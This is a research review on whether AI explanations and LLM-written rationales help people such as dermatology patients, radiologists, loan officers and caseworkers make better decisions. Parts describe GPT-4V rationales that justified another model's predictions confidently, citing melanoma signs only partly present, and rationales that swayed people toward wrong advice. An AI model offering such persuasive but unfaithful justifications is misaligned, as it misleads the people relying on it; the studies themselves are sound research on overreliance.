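Suppose 70 of every 100 loan applicants will repay. A bank that approves everyone will be right 70 times. If the best possible use of the applicants' files would give 85 right decisions, the files can add at most 15. A loan officer who already gets 83 right with the model's advice could gain at most two from an explanation, and a small experiment would probably miss that improvement. If she gets 72 right with the advice, she could gain up to 13, so an explanation that doesn't help has failed to produce an improvement that was possible.

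Guo and colleagues prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an ordinary explanation. The explanation program uses only the applicant's file and the model's output, so it can't add information about the applicant. An explanation can therefore help only because real people don't make full use of the information they already have. For example, it might draw a loan officer's attention to a late payment she overlooked.

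Before testing an explanation, researchers can collect people's decisions without it and calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she saw only those decisions. If her performance is close to $R_{\text{file}}$, the decisions already reflect most of the useful information in the files. If it is much lower, an explanation could improve the decisions. Researchers then run an ordinary randomised experiment to measure how much of the possible improvement people achieve.

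Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value of the information in the text. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with what people learned about the model from the explanations.

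In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. They were already good at this, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what their own decisions reflected. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure.

The best possible score is an estimate. With text or images, almost every case is unique, so a program could memorise the right answers and make the best possible score look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on new ones, but the estimate then depends on how the cases are grouped. If a doctor notices something about a patient that isn't in the file, the calculation also has to include her decisions as an extra source of information. Finally, the method measures an explanation's value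 only by the score the researchers have chosen. If that score is accuracy, the measure leaves out a rejected applicant's interest in knowing the reason.

### When explanations have helped

Explanations have helped people in some experiments. Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that saliency maps improved people's performance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's advice easy to check.

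The time it takes to check an AI's advice could explain many of the mixed results. Suppose the advice is wrong one time in ten and each mistake gives an employee an extra hour of work. Checking a recommendation saves her six minutes on average, so if a check takes ten minutes, she is better off trusting the AI. If an explanation cuts the check to two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. A saliency map can shorten a check this way when the answer is visible at the spot it marks. For example, if the map marks a suspected crack in a machine part, an inspector can look there and see whether the part is cracked.

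Most feature attributions don't make it easier to check an AI's output. A loan officer who sees a chart showing that income contributed heavily to a refusal still has to do the same work to find out whether the applicant would repay. A saliency map on an x-ray doesn't make checking easier either if the diagnosis depends on weighing the image against symptoms and blood tests, as it did for the clinicians in Jabbour's study.

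Guo and colleagues do not accept that an explanation has to let people verify the advice in order to help. A summary of a model's accuracy says nothing about whether a particular output is right, but a doctor who learns that the model is unreliable may pay more attention to what she knows about the patient. Their point is sound, though it favours information about reliability over the attributions and saliency maps that most experiments have tested. Jessica Hullman, one of the paper's authors, finds it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI, as she writes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*

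*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) re-analysed experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some saw a feature attribution, and others saw rules or a summary of how the model worked in general. Everyone also saw the model's confidence score. People shown rules or summaries followed correct advice about 49% of the time when the model's confidence was low and 73% when it was high. With feature attributions, the figures were about 59% and 81%.

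The AI's confidence therefore made more difference than the type of explanation. If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, they also help people decide which advice to doubt. The experiments can't show whether attributions were better than no explanation, because the analysis included no group without explanations. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, attributions seemed to make people who dislike effortful thinking less likely to copy its answer, and people who enjoy such thinking more likely to copy it. That result rests on only 133 decisions and could easily be due to chance.

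The evidence so far suggests that an explanation is most likely to improve decisions when people have missed something in the case, the explanation points them to it, and they can recognise it. The fraud analysts already knew which features suggested fraud, and the people judging book reviews could read the reviews themselves, so the explanations had little to add. The clinicians with biased models could have benefited, but they didn't recognise the warning in the explanations. These conditions explain the results in hindsight, and few researchers have varied them deliberately. A hospital or bank should therefore test an explanation on its own staff and cases, including realistic errors, and compare it with both the model's output alone and a placebo explanation.

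## Whether reasons written by language models help or mislead

A doctor looking at a saliency map has to work out what a highlighted patch means for her patient. A written rationale spares her that work because it connects features of the case to a conclusion in ordinary sentences. This could help her catch bad advice if she compares the rationale with the case, but it could also make bad advice more convincing if she doesn't. Written reasons often don't closely match the model's calculation, but a reason that points to something real in a scan could still help her.

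Three experiments have compared AI advice with and without written reasons. Radiologists made better diagnoses when the advice included reasons. People screening start-up proposals made no better decisions with reasons, and they rejected more good proposals. For lay people judging moles, reasons increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

### Lay people judging moles

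The skin experiments come from the dermatology study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. According to the December 2025 preprint by Xu and colleagues, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless, both with and without the AI's help. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, and the others also saw a saliency map, similar images or a rationale written by GPT-4V. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to people's accuracy.

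| Help given | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often, whatever it predicted.

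The quality of the reasons seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people still did better with rationales than with saliency maps or similar images. Lay people even found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The rationales rarely included invented symptoms. More often they cited textbook signs of melanoma that the mole showed only partly or unclearly, so checking for false statements would have missed much of the problem.

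### When a rationale beats a bare prediction

Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and these effects stay the same, the two kinds of help are equally good when

$$4.8\,a=6.5\,(1-a)$$

This gives $a\approx0.58$, so the rationale would fall behind if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Here the AI got 10 of 12 predictions right, or 83%, and the rationale came out 2.9 points ahead.

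That threshold is very uncertain. After statistical controls, Xu and colleagues estimated the rationale's extra harm at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. If the extra gain stayed at 4.8 points, the threshold could be anywhere from 6% to 66% across that interval.

With an AI that was right only 58% of the time, people would do worse with either kind of help than on their own. The rationale starts to beat no help when the AI is right about 61% of the time, and the bare prediction does at about 63%. Whenever the bare prediction is better than no help, the rationale is better still, so if all mistakes are equally bad, these figures give no reason to choose the bare prediction.

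But some medical mistakes do more harm than others. Across 1,200 photographs, people shown the rationale would give about 48 more right answers than people shown only the prediction when the AI was right, and about 13 fewer when it was wrong. Showing only the prediction would therefore be better if each of those 13 mistakes did more than 3.7 times as much harm as each of the 48 prevented. This could easily happen, because most of the improvement from AI help came from people recognising harmless moles, which saves them worry and perhaps a biopsy. Someone who wrongly believes that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor until it has spread.

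When the AI was wrong, the rationales also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. This matters because a person who is mistaken but unsure may still ask for a second opinion.

### Whether physicians resist bad advice

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average. Each physician typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without a medical history or an examination. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a rationale raised it by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better.

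Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. The lead author, Orson Xu, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's advice against her training, while a lay person uses the same text to form an initial opinion.

That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The accuracy of people who are right only about one time in nine can't fall much further. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would get the same score. The hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were usually right on their own, and biased models did lower their accuracy.

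A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative because it keeps the difficulty constant. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as getting every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. But this measure doesn't distinguish copying the AI from lacking skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and so be counted as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate on their own (65.8% against 72.5%). Counting how often people switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

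The rationales helped physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI. Their confidence remained a useful guide to their accuracy even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other kinds of help made their confidence less reliable. A physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, a benefit that diagnostic accuracy doesn't capture.

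### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both skin experiments, half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The other half saw the AI's answer first and later reconsidered with it hidden. Xu and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's answer first makes people defer to it more, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing it.

Their data give this only modest support. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 points higher when the AI went first, but this difference was not significant after controls. The largest increase was 19 points, among physicians who saw rationales. But the researchers had split 153 physicians into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points amounts to three or four people.

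Other evidence favours early advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Both findings make sense if advice has more influence on people who haven't made up their minds. Early advice would then do more good when it is right and more harm when it is wrong, much like the rationales in the mole experiment.

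In high-stakes decisions, it still helps to ask for the doctor's diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer. The hospital can then compare her first and final diagnoses and count how often the AI led her to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

Zewe describes a variant in which the doctor commits to a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. The AI would broaden her thinking instead of giving her a single answer to accept or reject. None of the three experiments tested this variant.

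### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues report the most favourable result for written reasons. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States and gave each of them 20 cases from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologist typed a diagnosis. A control group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer, step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for or against each.

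One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step answer gave melanoma of the eye as the diagnosis, based on the long blindness and the spread of the disease. The short answer suggested cancer that had spread, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

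Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists who saw the short answer or the list were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

Part of the 7.2-point gain in accuracy came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave short answers. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so one more correct diagnosis could raise their average accuracy by as much as $0.9/20$, or 4.5 points. If half of the radiologists would have solved that case despite wrong advice, the increase would be about 2 points. That would leave roughly 3 to 5 points for the reasoning itself.

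Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in several ways, with mixed results:

- When they controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists still did significantly better with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer.
- In the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer. This difference was not significant. The list did best, at 95.8%.
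- After controls for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was 7.0 points, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 14.9.
- After controls for decision time and the length of the advice and of the radiologists' answers, it was 2.5 points.

The last control probably removes too much, because step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and short answers 63, so adjusting for length comes close to adjusting for the reasoning. Comparing only cases with equally good advice also leaves out those where the AI made the most difference. It seems plausible that the reasoning added a few points, but each of these two groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists, too few to establish this firmly. A hospital choosing between the two prompts could reasonably care about the whole 7.2 points, since it would get the better diagnoses as well as the reasons.

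The paper is less convincing on why the reasoning helped. It proposes that step-by-step reasoning lets physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
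| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | no such cases | 63.3% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those given the short answer. They were most willing to accept a correct diagnosis when the reasoning was faulty. The reasoning seems mainly to have led them to follow more of the correct advice. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so they stood to gain from following it more often. The comparison is rough, though, because each form of advice was wrong in only a few cases, and these were not always the same ones.

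The list did much worse at protecting people from errors, even though it showed alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so physicians stop thinking of others. Designs that show evidence for several diagnoses may have the same problem, since the correct diagnosis may not be among them.

### Proposals that reviewers should have kept

The third experiment, described in *The Narrative AI Advantage* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, took place at MIT Solve, which funds start-ups working on social problems. In it, 228 people screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were mostly students. GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two required judgement, such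 as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an expert's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and reasons.

In that draft, a 2024 working paper, the researchers analysed whether people passed or rejected each proposal and how often they agreed with GPT-4. People working alone made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54% of cases. This rose to 73% when they saw only its recommendations and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The reasons made no difference when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, but on criteria that called for judgement, people followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons.

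Those 12 points are good news only if GPT-4 was right, which the draft's main results did not measure. The draft did warn that persuasive text could lead people to accept conclusions uncritically. Even so, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* called the version with reasons "particularly effective" because people followed it more.

The team then compared the decisions with experts' ratings of the proposals. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that people made better decisions with either kind of AI help than alone, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. The 2026 version, as Wright reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), finds that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The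 reasons led people to reject substantially more proposals that the experts would have kept, but according to the technology consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, they also led people to pass fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected.

When GPT-4 wrongly rejected good proposals, people overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time if they also saw reasons. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports these figures in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*.

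This finding may rest on very few proposals. GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48, and in the 2024 draft the reasons raised agreement with its rejections only from about 60% to 65%. If the reasons had no effect on the other rejections, a 40-point fall in overruling on just three or four wrongly rejected proposals would produce that rise. About 21 people judged each proposal in each condition, so the effect on those few could be real, but another set of proposals might give a different figure. The experts' ratings are also opinions, and nobody knows which of the rejected start-ups would have succeeded.

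The researchers attribute this to people reading the reasons instead of checking the proposal. People had a strong incentive to do so, because an on-screen timer counted down 2.5 minutes for each proposal. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of the five criteria. Reading all of it would take about four minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, not counting time to look at the proposal itself. People spent about the same time on each decision in all three conditions, so time spent on the reasons probably came out of the time for the proposal.

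Recordings of mouse clicks fit this explanation. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, the more people clicked around the page, the more likely they were to overrule it, especially if they had seen reasons. But people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to confirm their doubts, so the recordings don't show that checking changed anyone's mind.

### Why the results differ

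Expertise may not fully explain why radiologists gained from written reasons while lay people were easily misled, because at MIT Solve the reasons influenced experts and non-experts alike. An expert's knowledge may protect her only when the case contains something that could show the advice to be wrong. If a rationale mentions masses in the liver, a radiologist can look for them on the scan. Even an experienced reviewer has nothing definite to check when the rationale is that a start-up's plan is "unconvincing".

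The MIT Solve results support this, because the same people read reasons from the same model in the same format, and the reasons swayed them only on criteria that called for judgement. The support is limited because the researchers did not assign the criteria at random, and the proposals that failed on facts may have differed in other ways.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people answered questions about a passage using an AI's summary and explanation. Examining the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. The radiologists had a scan, a description of about 55 words and no upper time limit, while the MIT Solve reviewers had a whole application and a countdown.

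The lay people could see the mole that the rationale described and had no reason to hurry. But they needed to know how irregular a harmless mole's border can be to check a claim about an irregular border. A rationale could help by showing harmless moles with similar borders for comparison.

The experiments also produced their reasons differently. In the mole experiment, one model made the prediction and GPT-4V then had to justify it, even when the photograph suggested otherwise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 made its own diagnosis, and asking it to reason first seems to have improved its answers slightly. A hospital that uses a language model to explain another model's output could let the language model give a different answer and show the doctor when the two differ. The rationale would then serve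 as a second opinion, although both models might still make the same mistake.

### What results from GPT-4 say about newer models

All three experiments used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023. Current models are much more accurate, so the average effects are out of date. If correct and incorrect AI advice had the same effects as in the mole experiment, but the AI were right 95% of the time, predictions with rationales would raise lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points, and predictions alone would raise it by 7.4.

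But the effects would probably change. People who rarely catch an AI making a mistake have less reason to keep checking it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when their system was more accurate. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. A stronger model is less likely to misread an obvious scan, and when it is wrong, it can probably write a more convincing argument for its answer.

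The physicians in Yan and colleagues' study sometimes gave first place to wrong answers from a newer model, OpenAI's o3. But the study compared answers from different models, so it doesn't show what effect the reasons had on the rankings.

Repeating the mole experiment would be harder with a current model than with an older one. If one answer in six is wrong, 1,800 decisions include 300 made with wrong advice, but if one in 20 is wrong, researchers would need 6,000 decisions to get the same number. They could instead pick cases the model gets wrong, but participants might then notice the frequent errors and become more careful than they would be at work.

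## How professionals look at, use and avoid explanations

In experiments, researchers usually show people the explanation. At work, a radiologist with a hundred patients can skip it, and a loan officer may prefer not to know what it would show. An explanation can only protect a patient or an applicant if somebody reads it and has the time and means to act on it.

### Three tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, report on ten months spent observing 40 radiologists at a US teaching hospital. They watched more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each with its own AI tool. One tool marked possible nodules on lung scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated children's bone age from x-rays of the hand. None of the tools explained its results. Radiologists in all three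 departments formed their own judgement before opening the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their diagnoses. When the tool marked a spot, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule ends abruptly, so these checks could often show whether the spot was a nodule. In one case, the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined them, accepted two and rejected the third.

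The breast radiologists glanced at most marks and dismissed them. They each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. The bone-age radiologists had more time but less material to check. They compared a single x-ray with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age. When the tool gave an age such as 11 years and 8 months, they could only look at the same x-ray and textbook again.

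Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations "may enable but not guarantee" the kind of engagement they saw among the lung radiologists, who engaged this way without explanations. An explanation might have helped in assessing bone age. One radiologist said she might disagree with the tool if it was relying on the wrist bones, and a saliency map could have shown her whether it was. The tool's algorithm could produce such maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

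The researchers did not have long-term results for the patients, so they could not tell which department made the best use of its tool. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks. In one case, though, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it harmless. Taking the AI's result into account might have spared that patient a second visit.

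### Accepting part of the advice

Professionals making treatment decisions can do more with advice than accept or reject it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four patients with sepsis, using real hospital records. An AI recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers picked cases in which its recommendation differed from what doctors most often did.

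Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with only the AI's recommendation, one with the recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments. Clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart. But they made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Each condition included only 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

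In 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI, nothing the clinicians said suggested that the advice had influenced them. Half of the clinicians did what Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiating" with the advice. They might give the recommended fluids but not the vasopressor, or wait to see whether fluids worked before starting the drug. An experiment that records only agreement and disagreement would miss most of this.

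The model sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one treatment for each. The SHAP chart showed which measurements had put the patient in her group, but not why that group should receive that treatment, which is what the clinicians wanted to know. One clinician wondered why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would favour fluids over vasopressors, found no answer in the chart and did not follow the AI's recommendation. Even a perfectly faithful chart of the same kind would not have explained this.

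Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as from an ultrasound or from raising the patient's legs to test whether fluids would help. They trusted such tests more than any of the data available to the AI. Their preference seems reasonable, but the study can't show whether they were right to rely on their own judgement, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients.

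### What a risk score leaves out

Child welfare workers also rely on knowledge that a model lacks. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low risk scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on historical data and certain risk factors and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

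Their criticisms may well be correct, but a caseworker could make them about any score she disagreed with. An explanation could help her check whether they apply to a particular family. Her objection to a high score is strong if the score depends mainly on a report from ten years ago, but much weaker if it depends on three reports from the past month.

Workers can benefit from a score without copying it. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment that randomised whether child protection workers could see an algorithm's prediction for each family. Access to the tool reduced both disparities and harm to children. The workers' discussions shifted towards topics that complemented the information the tool used. One plausible reason is that the prediction had already summarised the records, leaving the team more time for everything else. This is much stronger evidence than interviews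 can give, but it concerns the value of having the tool, not of explaining it.

New staff may be less able to account for what a score leaves out. A study of a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. It warns that agencies with high staff turnover need ways to preserve what the senior workers know.

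### Where people look

People who read an explanation may spend less time on the case itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave eye-tracking glasses to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom managed wards or helped manage them. A program suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and the participants accepted or declined each. They did this once with a short reason beside each suggestion and once without.

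| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of viewing time on the suggestions | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of viewing time on the shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average number of suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Average confidence, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Rollwagen and colleagues think participants read the reasons partly in place of checking the plan, and were reassured by them. Some of the shift in attention could be due to the extra text to read. The average time spent on the plan fell from 124 seconds to 104, but with so few participants this could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so they can't tell whether looking at the plan less led to worse decisions.

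The program gave "reduction of overstaffing" as a reason when overstaffing was the problem the change reduced most, so its reasons were not invented afterwards to sound good. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still draw attention away from facts the program doesn't have, such as a promise to let a nurse attend a wedding. Three participants never noticed the reasons.

The same staff also had trouble with information about uncertainty. The program forecast how much care patients would need and drew a band around each forecast, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty. When asked to pick the most uncertain days, many chose those where the band was highest instead of widest, even though a note explained how to read it.

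In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would drop out. The participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation, although the researchers had assumed they would read every one. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown it did not follow it.

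The researchers acknowledge they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

Nobody catches the mistakes a person and an AI share if the person doesn't study the reasons for an answer they already accept, sensible as that seems. In this study, people's first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in about 57% of cases, and both be wrong in about one in six of those. The true proportion could be higher, because cases that are hard for people may also be hard for the AI. A faulty explanation could reveal a shared mistake, but people are least likely to read the explanation when they already agree with the AI.

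When people changed their answers, the explanations often didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Participants with no experience of AI who saw a written description of the important features switched to the AI's answer in 77% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. These participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and a professional who has to answer for a decision might read the explanations more carefully.

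### Preferring not to know

People may also avoid an explanation because of what it could reveal. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers for a private US lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

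About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid were more eager than others to see the scores but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

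This difference almost disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information. So these participants seem to have wanted to make the profitable decision without learning that it might be discriminatory, and were probably not just saving time. They weren't professional loan officers, but many loan officers also have a financial interest in repayment. A bank that relies on its staff to notice discrimination in explanations should therefore give that job to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the loans.

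Chan's second experiment shows that people also undervalue explanations when fairness isn't involved. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate.

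That news made the explanation more useful, because participants now had good reason to distrust the label if the gap had caused it, but the certificate gave them much less reason if something else had. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

This result matters for clinicians and caseworkers who rely on their own knowledge of a case. Someone who knows a fact that was not in the model's input needs to find out which part of the output that fact affects. She could learn this from a faithful explanation, but she may feel that her own knowledge makes the explanation unnecessary.

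### Three routes to overriding the AI

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to 26 people think aloud as they decided whether to follow an AI. Half of them judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed people's professions from short biographies. They overrode the AI in three main ways:

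- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot, and ignored the AI's prediction.
- They disagreed with the reasons. For example, some thought that age should count for more than education.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable in this case, such as mistakes it had made in similar ones.

Each person first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again with the AI's predictions, eight with feature attributions from LIME and eight with examples. The examples were the two most similar cases in the AI's training data, shown with both the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases. Adding up the decisions from both tasks gives these results:

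| Help given | People right when AI was right | People right when AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 44% | 61% |
| Prediction and feature attribution | 88% | 21% | 63% |
| Prediction and examples | 88% | 44% | 71% |

People used correct advice equally well with either kind of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, attributions were associated with a large fall in accuracy, while examples were not. People with examples were also more accurate overall than the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time.

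The attributions seem to have interfered with the first route. In the biographies, they appeared as coloured highlights on the text, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading more. The attributions also made the second route harder, because people had to judge whether each feature had the right weight. Few people can say exactly how much age should affect a prediction of someone's income. It is easier to see that two people have similar jobs and ask whether their differences matter.

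The examples helped most with the third route. In 23 decisions made with examples, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. It was wrong about the new case every time, and people gave the right answer in 20 of them. When the AI was wrong about the new case but had been right about both similar ones, people were right in only 9 of 33 decisions. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing the AI's record on similar cases, not from learning how it had calculated its answer.

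That could explain why examples worked better here than in the chest x-ray and dermatology experiments, where people saw only images that matched the AI's label. A hospital could instead retrieve the most similar patients, whatever their diagnosis, and show what the model predicted for each.

Chen and colleagues treat their figures as exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and the researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. A more accurate model would get fewer similar cases wrong, so this warning would appear less often. The warning would also be less useful if the AI sometimes got the new case right after getting both similar ones wrong, which never happened in this study.

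### Making people think first

Some designs try to make people think harder before they accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which three such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People liked these designs less, and staff may find ways around a tool they dislike. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, answering first also improved people's performance with the AI.

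But people who have committed to an answer may hold on to it even when the AI is right. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with it. In Spillner and colleagues' study, where everyone answered first, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. When they disagreed with the AI and it was right, they rejected its advice about half the time. Their final accuracy of 72.3% was no better than if they had copied the AI every time. In the dermatology experiments, whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference to accuracy.

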